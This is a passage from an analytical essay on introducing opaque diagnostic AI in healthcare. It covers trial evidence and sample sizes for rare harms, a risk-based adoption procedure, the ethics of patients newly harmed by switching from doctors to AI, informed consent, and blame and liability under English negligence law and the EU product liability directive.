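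The MASAI trial comes closer to that standard than most studies of medical AI. It randomly assigned about 53,000 women to screening with AI and as many to screening without it. Based on the published rates, about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other group were diagnosed with cancer between screenings.

Counting these cancers measures harm much better than an error rate on old mammograms does. A fast-growing cancer that both the AI and the radiologist missed would probably be counted, whether the cause was an invisible pattern in the image or an ordinary oversight. But every cancer counts equally, although some are much more dangerous than others, and the count doesn't show how many women died.

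Radiologists with AI also found about 75 more cancers at screening than those without it. This benefits the women whose cancers would have become dangerous, but some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Treating these slow-growing cancers would harm the women who have them, and an outcome trial would need many years of follow-up to weigh that harm against lives saved.

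Many other trials measure something less directly related to patients' health. The 20 colonoscopy trials showed that AI helped doctors find more adenomas, but not that fewer patients got bowel cancer. The primary care trial that Tsuei mentions found that visits improved. Both improvements probably make patients healthier, but beta-carotene also seemed likely to help until trials found more lung cancers among smokers who took it.

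### How many patients a rare harm takes

Even a well-run trial can miss a rare disaster. Suppose an AI causes a catastrophe in 1 of every 10,000 patients, and doctors never cause that kind of catastrophe. If a trial uses the AI to diagnose 1,000 patients, there is a 90% chance that none of them will suffer it. With 10,000 patients, the chance is still 37%. Researchers would need about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing it, because the chance that all 30,000 avoid it is 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%.

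If the harm also happens without AI, one case proves nothing, and researchers have to compare two rates. For rare harms, the usual formula is roughly:

patients in each group = 7.85 × (first rate + second rate) ÷ (difference between the rates)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. The trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and only a 5% chance of reporting one if there is none. Here is what it takes to detect an extra harm of 1 in 10,000:

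| Harm with doctors | Harm with AI | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000, all with the AI, to see one case |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | about 470,000 |
| 10 in 10,000 | 11 in 10,000 | about 3.3 million |

The bottom row may be the most realistic for serious harm in general. Newman-Toker and colleagues put the risk of such harm from a missed diagnosis at less than 1 in 1,000 visits, or 10 in 10,000. Americans make 1.3 billion health care visits each year, so an extra 1 in 10,000 would mean 130,000 more people seriously harmed annually.

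MASAI was not large enough to rule out a difference of this size. There were 2.1 fewer cancers between screenings per 10,000 women with AI, but a rough calculation from the numbers of cancers gives a margin of error of about 4.9 either way. The result is therefore compatible with AI preventing seven of these cancers per 10,000 women or causing radiologists to miss almost three more.

Hospitals don't necessarily have to wait for a trial of 3.3 million people. Suppose an AI reduces serious harm from 10 to 7 patients in 10,000, and one of those 7 suffers a new kind of catastrophe. A trial with about 300,000 patients would probably show that the AI does less harm overall, even if nobody realised that it had caused the catastrophes. The 7 already include the catastrophes, so patients would still be safer with the AI. A hidden rare harm can change this conclusion only if the trial doesn't count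 it or if it becomes more common later.

Researchers can also look for rare harms without a huge trial. If an AI always misses a disease that one patient in 10,000 has, testing it on 30 old scans of that disease would expose the problem. But somebody has to think of collecting those scans, and if the AI's failures depend on a feature that people can't see and hospitals don't record, nobody could collect examples of it.

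An interpretable model has an advantage here, since people can spot something like the asthma rule before it harms any patients.

### What can change after a trial

Testing an AI on many patients doesn't help much if they all come from a few hospitals. Suppose the AI fails badly with a camera that one hospital in 20 uses. A trial in four randomly chosen hospitals has an 81% chance of including none with that camera, whether it covers 1,000 patients or a million. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the trial would need 59 hospitals.

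The hip fracture network's results at Stanford show that this is a practical concern. Durán and Jongsma also say that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, differed between the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen.

Software can also change after a trial. Aspirin is the same molecule it was a century ago, but AI companies replace their models so often that o1 was already old when the Boston study appeared. A trial that follows patients for years may evaluate a program that nobody sells by the time it finishes. The manufacturer could keep selling the tested version, but patients would miss later improvements.

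A compromise would be to run each new version on a large set of old cases before releasing it. If the new version changes 200 of 10,000 diagnoses, doctors can check whether those 200 changes are improvements. This is much quicker than a new trial, but it wouldn't show whether doctors catch the new version's mistakes as often as the old one's.

A trial also tests a particular way of using the AI. MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, so it can't show what would happen if the AI worked alone. In the invented case, the doctor and AI together did 90 units of harm and the AI alone did 120, so a hospital that removed the doctor after a successful trial of the pair would increase harm by a third.

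Even if the hospital keeps a doctor to check the AI's output, the same program could do more harm than it did in the trial. Radiologists who trained with the AI may catch fewer of its mistakes than those in the trial did.

*Black-box assisted medical decisions* proposes that a doctor may use an opaque AI if she can independently confirm its answer, as a writer can confirm that a spelling checker has found a real mistake. This rule seems to need less testing, and it works well when the AI suggests a disease the doctor hadn't thought of, because she can order a test for it. But it doesn't protect patients when the AI and the doctor both overlook a disease.

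### A procedure for introducing opaque AI

*When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* (Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2025) proposes a procedure for deciding how much testing a system needs before hospitals use it. The procedure is based on the system's risk and does not require that anyone can interpret the system. The National Research Foundation of Singapore and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, funded the work.

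The hospital first asks whether there is a reasonable scientific case for using the AI. This needn't include clinical evidence, and for general-purpose AI it can come from fields such as education or finance. The hospital then looks for ways the AI could fail in practice, such as incompatible equipment or patients unlike those in its training data, and tries to prevent them. It also checks that the AI meets legal requirements. Finally, it weighs the possible harms and benefits and places the AI in one of three classes:

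| Risk class | Examples | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal (standard use) | Writing discharge summaries, analysing diagnostic images | Introduce it with little human oversight and monitor the results |
| Moderate (innovative use) | Judging how urgent emergency patients are, allocating donated livers | Get approval from a research ethics committee, have people oversee it and compare it with usual care, for example in a randomised trial |
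| High (experimental use) | Selecting embryos for IVF | Get the same approval and oversight, and begin with early studies of whether it is safe and useful |

In every class, the hospital also considers the cost and asks for patients' consent if they will deal with the AI directly. It keeps monitoring the AI and moves it to another class if new evidence changes the estimated risk.

Allen and colleagues apply this to Consent-GPT, a proposed chatbot that would discuss an operation with patients before they agree to it. They class it as moderate risk. People might review every conversation at first and later only those that the chatbot, a clinician or the patient flags as difficult. That would save staff time, but perhaps nobody would flag a conversation in which the chatbot confidently gave a patient false information that sounded right.

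To weigh harms and benefits, Allen and colleagues multiply three quantities:

risk = probability of harm × severity × uncertainty

Uncertainty is 1 divided by confidence, which runs from 0 to 1. Halving the hospital's confidence in its estimates doubles the calculated risk, which is a sensible precaution. But Allen and colleagues calculate the expected benefit in the same way. A benefit worth 10 units with a 50% probability counts as 5 when the hospital is fully confident, and as 10 when its confidence is only 0.5. Taken literally, the formula makes the AI look more beneficial when the evidence is weaker. If the hospital is equally unsure about the harms and the benefits, the uncertainty cancels out of the comparison. It would make more sense to multiply the benefits by confidence instead.

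The lowest class, standard use, is also too lenient for AI that reads scans. Allen and colleagues define it as use that adds no risk beyond what current practice accepts. A hospital can't know that a scan-reading AI meets this condition without comparing it with radiologists, yet an AI in this class can skip the comparative trial. The critical misses in the Danish study and the hip fracture network's failure at Stanford show why skipping it is risky. The procedure allows a hospital to run an AI silently on its own patients first, as Mass General Brigham did with the sepsis model, and this step should be compulsory for AI that reads scans.

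Allen and colleagues would let a hospital consider introducing the AI even when experts reasonably disagree about whether its benefits outweigh its risks. They compare this to letting surgeons try new techniques within ethical and regulatory limits. But hundreds of hospitals could adopt the same AI before the disagreement is settled, so a failure could harm many more patients than one surgeon's failed technique would. The argument for allowing it is stronger if only a few hospitals start and the others wait for their results.

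Allen and colleagues admit that risks and benefits may be hard to estimate, partly because hospitals may have no records of how well people did the same job. They suggest using human clinicians as the benchmark until better evidence exists. To apply that benchmark to diagnosis, a hospital would need to know how many mistakes its doctors make and how much harm those mistakes do.

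## Who is harmed, what patients are owed and who answers for it

Suppose a hospital has measured its doctors' mistakes and found that an AI does less harm in total. The AI will still give some patients a wrong diagnosis that a doctor would have avoided. Those patients could reasonably ask whether the hospital has wronged them, what it should have told them beforehand and who will pay for their injuries.

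### Patients the doctor would have got right

Of 1,000 invented patients, a doctor would misdiagnose 100 and an AI 50. To keep things simple, every wrong diagnosis does the same amount of harm and nobody catches any of them. The AI's errors aren't just half of the doctor's, because 20 of its 50 affect people the doctor would have got right:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 880 | 20 |
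| Doctor wrong | 70 | 30 |

Switching to the AI spares 70 patients a wrong diagnosis and gives one to 20 others. Another 30 get a wrong diagnosis either way.

The hospital can't tell from the error rates how many patients the switch newly harms. With the same rates of 10% and 5%, the number could be from zero to 50, depending on how often the doctors and the AI are wrong about the same patient. To find out, the hospital has to have both diagnose the same people.

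Once the AI works alone, the hospital may eventually learn which 50 patients the AI misdiagnosed, but not which 20 of them a doctor would have diagnosed correctly. As far as anyone can tell, each of the 50 has a 40% chance of being one of the 20.

### Whether "do no harm" forbids the switch

Utilitarians, who judge an action by its total effect on wellbeing, would approve of the switch because it leaves 50 fewer people with a wrong diagnosis. A common objection is that the 70 who gain and the 20 who lose are different people, so a woman who goes home with an undetected clot doesn't benefit from a stranger's correct diagnosis.

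Some philosophers who take this objection seriously still allow adding up harms across people when each person stands to lose about the same amount, as here. But they reject letting many small benefits outweigh one person's huge loss. Suppose an AI spared 2,000 people a needless blood test but caused one more death. If a death counts as 1,000 units of harm and a needless blood test as 1, the AI does less harm in total, yet many people would refuse to use it. So an AI that does less harm in total can still be the wrong choice if the reduction comes mostly from trivial benefits.

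The duty not to harm is a more direct challenge to the switch to AI. In the essay *Iatrogenic to AI-trogenic Harm*, the master's student De Kok treats "first, do no harm" as central to medical ethics and warns against tolerating harm from AI for the sake of progress. Read strictly, the principle forbids the switch. On that reading, a hospital may not hurt 20 patients to help 70, just as a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs.

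The principle can't forbid all harm, or doctors could never prescribe chemotherapy. De Kok agrees, in a reply to a reader, that hair loss from chemotherapy is an inherent risk of treatment and not a mistake. The comparison with the surgeon is also poor. The surgeon needs his victim's organs, but the 70 patients gain nothing from the harm to the 20, and the hospital would prefer that the AI got all 90 right.

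Keeping the doctor is also a choice, and it leaves 70 people with wrong diagnoses that the AI would have avoided. The strict reading favors whichever method the hospital already uses. If the hospital had started with the AI, the same reading would forbid switching to the doctor, because those 70 people would become worse off.

The duty not to harm can still matter, because many people think causing an injury is worse than failing to prevent one. Suppose the AI's 50 errors all led to needless operations, which injure patients directly, and the doctor's 100 errors were all missed diseases, such as clots, which injure patients because nobody treats them. Even if the injuries were equally bad, someone who thought causing an injury was more than twice as bad as failing to prevent one would keep the doctor.

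The best argument for the switch is based on each patient's chances before anyone knows who will get a wrong diagnosis. If nothing distinguishes the patients in advance, each has a 10% risk of a wrong diagnosis with the doctor and a 5% risk with the AI. Each has a 7% chance of being spared by the switch and a 2% chance of being newly harmed by it. Every patient would choose the AI out of self-interest alone, so the hospital isn't asking anyone to accept a greater risk for other people's benefit.

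About 20 people will certainly lose out if the hospital switches to the AI, and their injuries are no milder because nobody knows their names yet. But about 70 will just as certainly lose out if it keeps the doctor. Every patient had reason to want the switch for her own sake, so forbidding it under "do no harm" would be a strange way to protect patients.

But an average risk of 5% doesn't mean that everyone's risk has fallen. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 patients have a scarred lung, and all 20 of the newly harmed patients are among them:

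| | Patients | Doctor's errors | AI's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarred lung | 40 | 4 (10%) | 22 (55%) |
| Everyone else | 960 | 96 (10%) | 28 (2.9%) |

The patients with scarred lungs have a strong complaint, since the switch raises their risk of a wrong diagnosis from 10% to 55%. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, objects that judging AI by its overall accuracy can sacrifice "the few" for "the many". The hospital can avoid that sacrifice here by sending these 40 patients to the doctor and using the AI for the rest, which would lead to 32 wrong diagnoses instead of the 50 expected if the AI diagnosed everyone.

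It's harder to say what the hospital has done wrong if it doesn't know that the AI endangers patients with scarred lungs. Rathkopf and Heinrichs borrow an example to distinguish risk from uncertainty. Someone who sees a harmless snake and thinks it may be poisonous is uncertain but not at risk. The patients with scarred lungs feel safe but are in danger. If the hospital tested the AI carefully, it can say that the switch was in everyone's interest on the evidence it had. It has a much weaker excuse if it never checked, particularly if it already had the scans and the true diagnoses on file.

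### What a doctor can tell a patient

Even if the AI lowers a patient's risk, she may not be able to make a good decision about her treatment. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that opaque AI prevents doctors and patients from deciding together. If an AI is more accurate and better informed than any doctor, they argue, doctors should normally adopt its conclusions, as a general practitioner adopts a specialist's reading of a scan. But a doctor who doesn't know why the AI reached its conclusion can't explain it to the patient, who then lacks information she needs to make a rational choice.

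Their example is a patient called Mary. An AI trained on the records of millions of patients estimates that she has a 92% chance of developing an aggressive breast cancer. The pattern behind this estimate involves hundreds of facts about her, and researchers can't even guess at a biological cause. When Mary asks why her risk is so high, her doctor can't explain it.

In a second version, the AI also ranks Mary's treatments, with surgery to remove both breasts first. It gives hormone treatment, which Mary would much prefer, a low chance of success. Her doctor can explain the side effects of each and discuss what matters to her, but can't explain why the AI's estimate for hormone treatment is so low.

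In a footnote, Bjerring and Busch doubt that it would be "even minimally informative" for the doctor to tell Mary about the AI's record. They imagine a doctor saying that the system has somehow, after a complex analysis of people like Mary, reliably found that she is in danger.

That doctor could also tell Mary that of every 100 women to whom the AI gave a score like hers, about 92 developed the cancer within ten years. She could add that the test included few women under 40 and that the AI did worse at one hospital with older scanners. If Mary is 35, she has a good reason to want a second opinion. If she is 60, she knows roughly how likely the cancer is, which matters more for her decision than how the AI calculated it.

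Mary may be asking why she should believe the number she was given for her risk, and the AI's track record is a good answer to that. But she may want to know what in her body or her life has put her in danger, which the track record doesn't explain. The cause could matter a lot, for example if she could change it or if her daughters might share it.

Treatment rankings are more difficult. Perhaps the AI ranks the hormones low because doctors mostly gave them to women too frail for surgery. Those women would have done worse on any treatment, so the ranking would mislead an otherwise healthy woman like Mary, much as the asthma rule would have misled hospitals. A record of correct predictions wouldn't reveal this error. Mary needs either a reason her doctor can check or a trial that randomly assigned similar women to the two treatments. Bjerring and Busch's argument therefore seems stronger for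 choosing a treatment than for diagnosis.

They also respond to London's point that doctors already use treatments nobody can explain. A doctor may not know how an ordinary blood test works, but some specialist does. If nobody knows why a drug works, the doctor can at least describe the trial, including the participants' age, sex and ethnicity. But an AI may have relied on a baffling mixture of facts, such as a patient's coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy.

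But this compares two kinds of information. The participants in a drug trial are like the patients on whom researchers tested the AI, and a company can publish those patients' age, sex and ethnicity even if the AI is opaque. The coffee and the holidays are more like the chemistry of the drug, which in this example nobody understands either. A doctor would have nothing to say if the company kept its test results secret. Bjerring and Busch note that nobody required AI developers to publish information about when their systems fail, but set that problem aside.

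An explanation can also help a patient in ways that an accuracy figure can't. She may find it easier to accept an upsetting diagnosis if she can see how the doctor reached it, or to continue a treatment with unpleasant side effects if she knows why she needs it. Bjerring and Busch worry that a doctor may even recommend a worse treatment because the patient will trust it more. But they acknowledge that patients differ in how much they want to take part in decisions about their care, and that many medical AI systems will be less opaque than the one in Mary's case.

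English law requires something close to the fuller statement Mary's doctor could make. Since a 2015 Supreme Court case, *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, doctors have had to tell patients about material risks, meaning those a reasonable person would consider significant. According to Berz, patients are entitled to know when an AI plays a meaningful part in their diagnosis or treatment, but they don't need a technical account of it, just as they don't need one of a drug.

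If a hospital knows that its AI does worse for a certain group, Berz thinks it may have to tell patients in that group, so a patient with a scarred lung should hear about the 55%. If the hospital has never tested the AI on such patients, Berz thinks it may have no such duty, because the danger is only an abstract possibility. This could reward hospitals for not testing. The law may partly prevent that, since Berz also suggests that using an AI on a group it hasn't been tested on could itself be negligent.

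Rathkopf and Heinrichs think patients may also need to hear about strange errors, which they expect to be hard to explain to people without technical training. But a doctor could say, "This program is wrong less often than we are. Very occasionally it makes a mistake that no doctor would make, and we can't predict when."

### Blame for errors nobody could foresee

If an AI makes such a mistake, the patient may want to know whose fault it was. Rathkopf and Heinrichs start from a common view in philosophy that people deserve blame only if they were aware of the probable consequences of their actions and aware that those consequences mattered morally. The engineers who built the AI couldn't have known what its strange errors would be or how bad they would be, because people can't see what triggers these errors and wouldn't think of the answers that result.

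Ignorance isn't always an excuse. A doctor who prescribes penicillin without asking about allergies is to blame if the patient reacts, because she should have asked. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that engineers are not similarly negligent when a network makes strange errors. They say the engineers could not have found out what form these errors would take, because no one has yet developed a general theory of how networks pick up odd patterns.

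They also consider a rule that would let hospitals use an AI only if no possible input led to an answer further than a set limit, δ (delta), from the correct one. Experts would agree on how much diagnoses differ from one another and set the limit. But nobody can try every possible input, so developers can report only that they haven't yet seen an answer beyond the limit, which isn't much more than careful developers can say already.

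Rathkopf and Heinrichs disagree with philosophers who conclude that nobody is responsible when a learning machine does harm. Many of an AI's errors aren't strange, and developers who don't test for those properly, or who ignore the results, deserve some blame. Everyone who knows that strange errors happen should also allow for them when deciding how to use an AI, even without knowing what they will be. And if developers, hospitals or doctors hide this problem from patients, they are to blame for harm the patients couldn't have foreseen.

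This seems broadly right, but the claim that engineers could have done nothing is too strong. The auditors of the hip fracture network found that it was weak on distorted bones, and they even found one rather strange error, the badly displaced fracture it had missed. They couldn't have predicted that particular error, but a company that sold the network without such an audit would deserve blame for not looking. A hospital that read the audit and still used the network without a second check would also deserve some blame.

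Blame is also hard to assign because many people help to build a medical AI. One company may develop a general network, another may adapt it to chest X-rays, and a hospital may choose the threshold. Each may have done its part reasonably well. Rathkopf and Heinrichs think patients may sometimes want to see someone punished when nobody deserves it. Both authors would still look for people who behaved badly, but they want patients to be able to get compensation without waiting for the result.

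### When a doctor may be negligent

Courts have to decide whether a doctor was careless even when philosophers can't agree on who deserves blame. Under an English rule from *Bolam* (1957), a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did as proper. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that this opinion has to be logical. So a doctor who ignored a useful new test couldn't necessarily defend herself by saying her colleagues ignored it too.

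Berz concludes that English doctors currently have no general duty to follow an AI, even one that is more accurate than the average doctor. An AI with an error rate of 5% is more accurate than doctors who average 10%, but a specialist who is wrong in only 3% of such cases would do worse by always following it. To prove negligence, a patient would have to show that the AI's advantage mattered for that particular patient and doctor.

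Berz proposes that doctors should normally have to explain ignoring an AI's recommendation only if regulators have approved the AI, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in medical terms why it made the recommendation. The doctor could then justify the decision by showing, for instance, that the patient was unlike those the AI was designed for, but a vague feeling of unease wouldn't be enough.

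A doctor can also be negligent for following an AI. Berz imagines a program for finding early brain tumours that misses one, so the doctor orders no further tests and the patient suffers irreversible harm. If NICE has endorsed the program, relying on it seems reasonable at first, but it may not be if the doctor used it for a purpose it wasn't designed for, or ignored symptoms or test results that contradicted it. When a patient's life is at stake and the AI gives no discernible reason for its answer, Berz thinks the doctor may have to investigate further. If an examination or another test confirms the answer, she can rely on it even if she can't tell how the AI reached it.

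These are one legal scholar's proposals for applying existing rules, and courts may not adopt them. They cover programs that find patterns in medical data, but not generative AI such as chatbots. Their weakest part is the condition that the doctor must be able to understand the AI's recommendation. Berz suggests that heat maps and similar explanations could meet it, but in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, such explanations didn't stop a biased AI from misleading clinicians. An AI that had saved lives in a large trial but offered no explanation would fail Berz's test, while a less reliable one with a heat map could pass. Good trial results and clear information about an AI's limits would be a better basis for a duty to follow it.

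A developer or hospital can't escape liability in England just because nobody foresaw a particular error. Generally, only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, and a wrong diagnosis is an obvious danger of diagnostic AI. But the law doesn't require people to eliminate every small risk. Berz cites *Bolton v Stone*, a 1951 case in which a cricket ball hit a passer-by and the judges didn't think the club had to stop playing. By analogy, a hospital might not have to give up a very beneficial AI because of a small remaining danger.

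The patient must also show that the negligence probably caused her injury. Suppose a court found the hospital negligent for replacing the doctor with the AI. Each of the 50 patients the AI misdiagnosed would have to show that the doctor would probably have diagnosed her correctly. On the figures alone, the chance of that is only 40%, so all 50 would lose, including the 20 newly harmed patients, whom the doctor would have diagnosed correctly.

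Now suppose the hospital had kept the doctor and the court decided this was negligent. The AI would have had a 70% chance of correctly diagnosing each of the 100 patients the doctor misdiagnosed. On the figures alone, all 100 would win, including the 30 whom the AI would also have misdiagnosed. According to Berz, English judges are reluctant to decide individual cases on statistics alone, so they would look for other evidence about each patient.

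That evidence may exist only in the hospital's records. If a hospital had a duty to keep the AI's output and didn't, a court may draw conclusions in the patient's favour. Berz writes that whoever uses a black box may not be allowed to use its opacity to avoid responsibility.

The EU's AI Act will require hospitals to keep the logs of high-risk AI for at least six months, but the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A missed cancer may not cause symptoms for years, and by then the hospital could have deleted the logs.

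### What the EU's product liability rules presume

A patient in the EU can claim compensation from the manufacturer instead of suing a doctor or hospital, because *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product. She has to prove that the program was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, and EU countries must write it into their laws by 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still covers earlier products, which include most of the AI that hospitals use today. Each country's law still governs claims that a doctor was negligent, since the EU has withdrawn its proposal for a separate AI liability directive.

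Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One wrong diagnosis doesn't prove a defect, because every diagnostic test is sometimes wrong. A program also isn't defective merely because a better one exists. The directive doesn't specify whether people are entitled to expect an AI to be as safe as a doctor, or safer. A company could point out that its AI makes half as many errors as doctors. The patient could reply that nobody expects a program sold to hospitals to miss more than half of the clots in people with scarred lungs.

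To prove a defect in an opaque system, a patient would normally need expert help and access to the company's files. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The explanatory notes in the Council of the European Union's text give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction, but a program that wrongly reports "no clot" is a much less obvious case.

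Disclosure may not help if the AI is too complex for anyone to understand. In that case, the court must presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, or both, if two conditions hold:

- The patient faces excessive difficulty in proving it, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity.
- She shows that it is likely.

The notes mention machine learning, innovative medical devices and the need to explain "the inner workings of an AI system" as reasons why proof may be too difficult. The patient doesn't have to explain how the AI works or why that makes her case hard to prove. The company can challenge everything, including whether her difficulties are excessive.

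Opacity therefore lowers the standard of proof for the patient, but doesn't automatically win her the case. She has to show only that her claim is likely to be true, whereas courts in many countries normally demand a high degree of probability. Suppose the company's files show that the AI misdiagnoses 55% of patients with a scarred lung and 2.9% of others. A woman with a scarred lung whose clot the AI missed has good evidence that the AI was defective and that the defect caused the error. The company could still win by showing that her clot was invisible on the scan.

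The presumption is much less useful to a patient who suffers an isolated, strange error. If the AI has a good record and no one can find other cases like hers, she may be unable to show that a defect is even likely. So the rule, which was designed for cases that are hard to explain, could give the least help to patients whose cases are the hardest to explain.

Courts had already made some claims easier under the old directive. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a pacemaker or implanted defibrillator could count as defective if it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate, without proof that the individual device was faulty. The reasoning suits AI, since every copy of a program has the same flaws.

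The company can escape liability for a defective AI by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so the company's own ignorance isn't enough. Rathkopf and Heinrichs's view that nobody can foresee strange errors in detail seems to support this defence.

Whether this defence works may depend on how a court describes the defect. If the defect is that the AI is prone to radical errors, researchers have known about that danger for years. If the defect is the AI's reaction to one invisible pattern in a scan, perhaps nobody could have found it. A company that still controls the product after launch, for instance by supplying updates, must also show that the defect remained undiscoverable throughout that time. EU countries may remove this defence for particular kinds of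 product if that serves the public interest, and medical AI seems a good candidate.

A hospital can also be liable as a manufacturer under the directive if it substantially modifies an AI outside the original company's control and then puts it into service. Retraining an AI on local patients might count as a substantial modification if it created a new danger or increased an existing one. This liability could discourage hospitals from adapting an AI to their patients, even when doing so would make the AI safer.

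### Compensation without a culprit

The EU's rules provide part of what Rathkopf and Heinrichs want, because a patient can get compensation without proving that anyone behaved badly. But the AI must still be defective. If a court decides that an AI with 50 errors per 1,000 patients is as safe as people are entitled to expect, none of those 50 patients has a claim against its manufacturer, however badly the error hurt them.

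The directive also allows countries to set up funds for people who can't get compensation because nobody is liable under its rules or the company has gone bankrupt. The provision covers only damage from defective products, so a patient could benefit if nobody could have discovered the defect, but not if the AI made an error that people should expect.

A no-fault scheme could fill this gap by paying patients for serious injuries from wrong diagnoses, whether or not the AI was defective. Berz thinks such schemes may be a better answer in some areas than stretching negligence law. They would suit the 20 newly harmed patients because nobody would have to work out which of the 50 they were. The switch hurts these 20 but benefits the 70 patients it spares and the hospital, which saves money on their care, so there is a good case for sharing the cost.

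However, a compensation scheme that covered only AI could lead some hospitals to keep using doctors even where AI would injure fewer patients. Suppose a wrong diagnosis seriously injures 1 in 1,000 of the AI's patients and 2 in 1,000 of the doctor's, and each injured patient receives €100,000. If hospitals funded the scheme, they would pay an average of €100 for each patient the AI diagnosed and nothing for each patient the doctor diagnosed. If the scheme covered both, they would pay €100 per patient for the AI and €200 per patient for the doctor.
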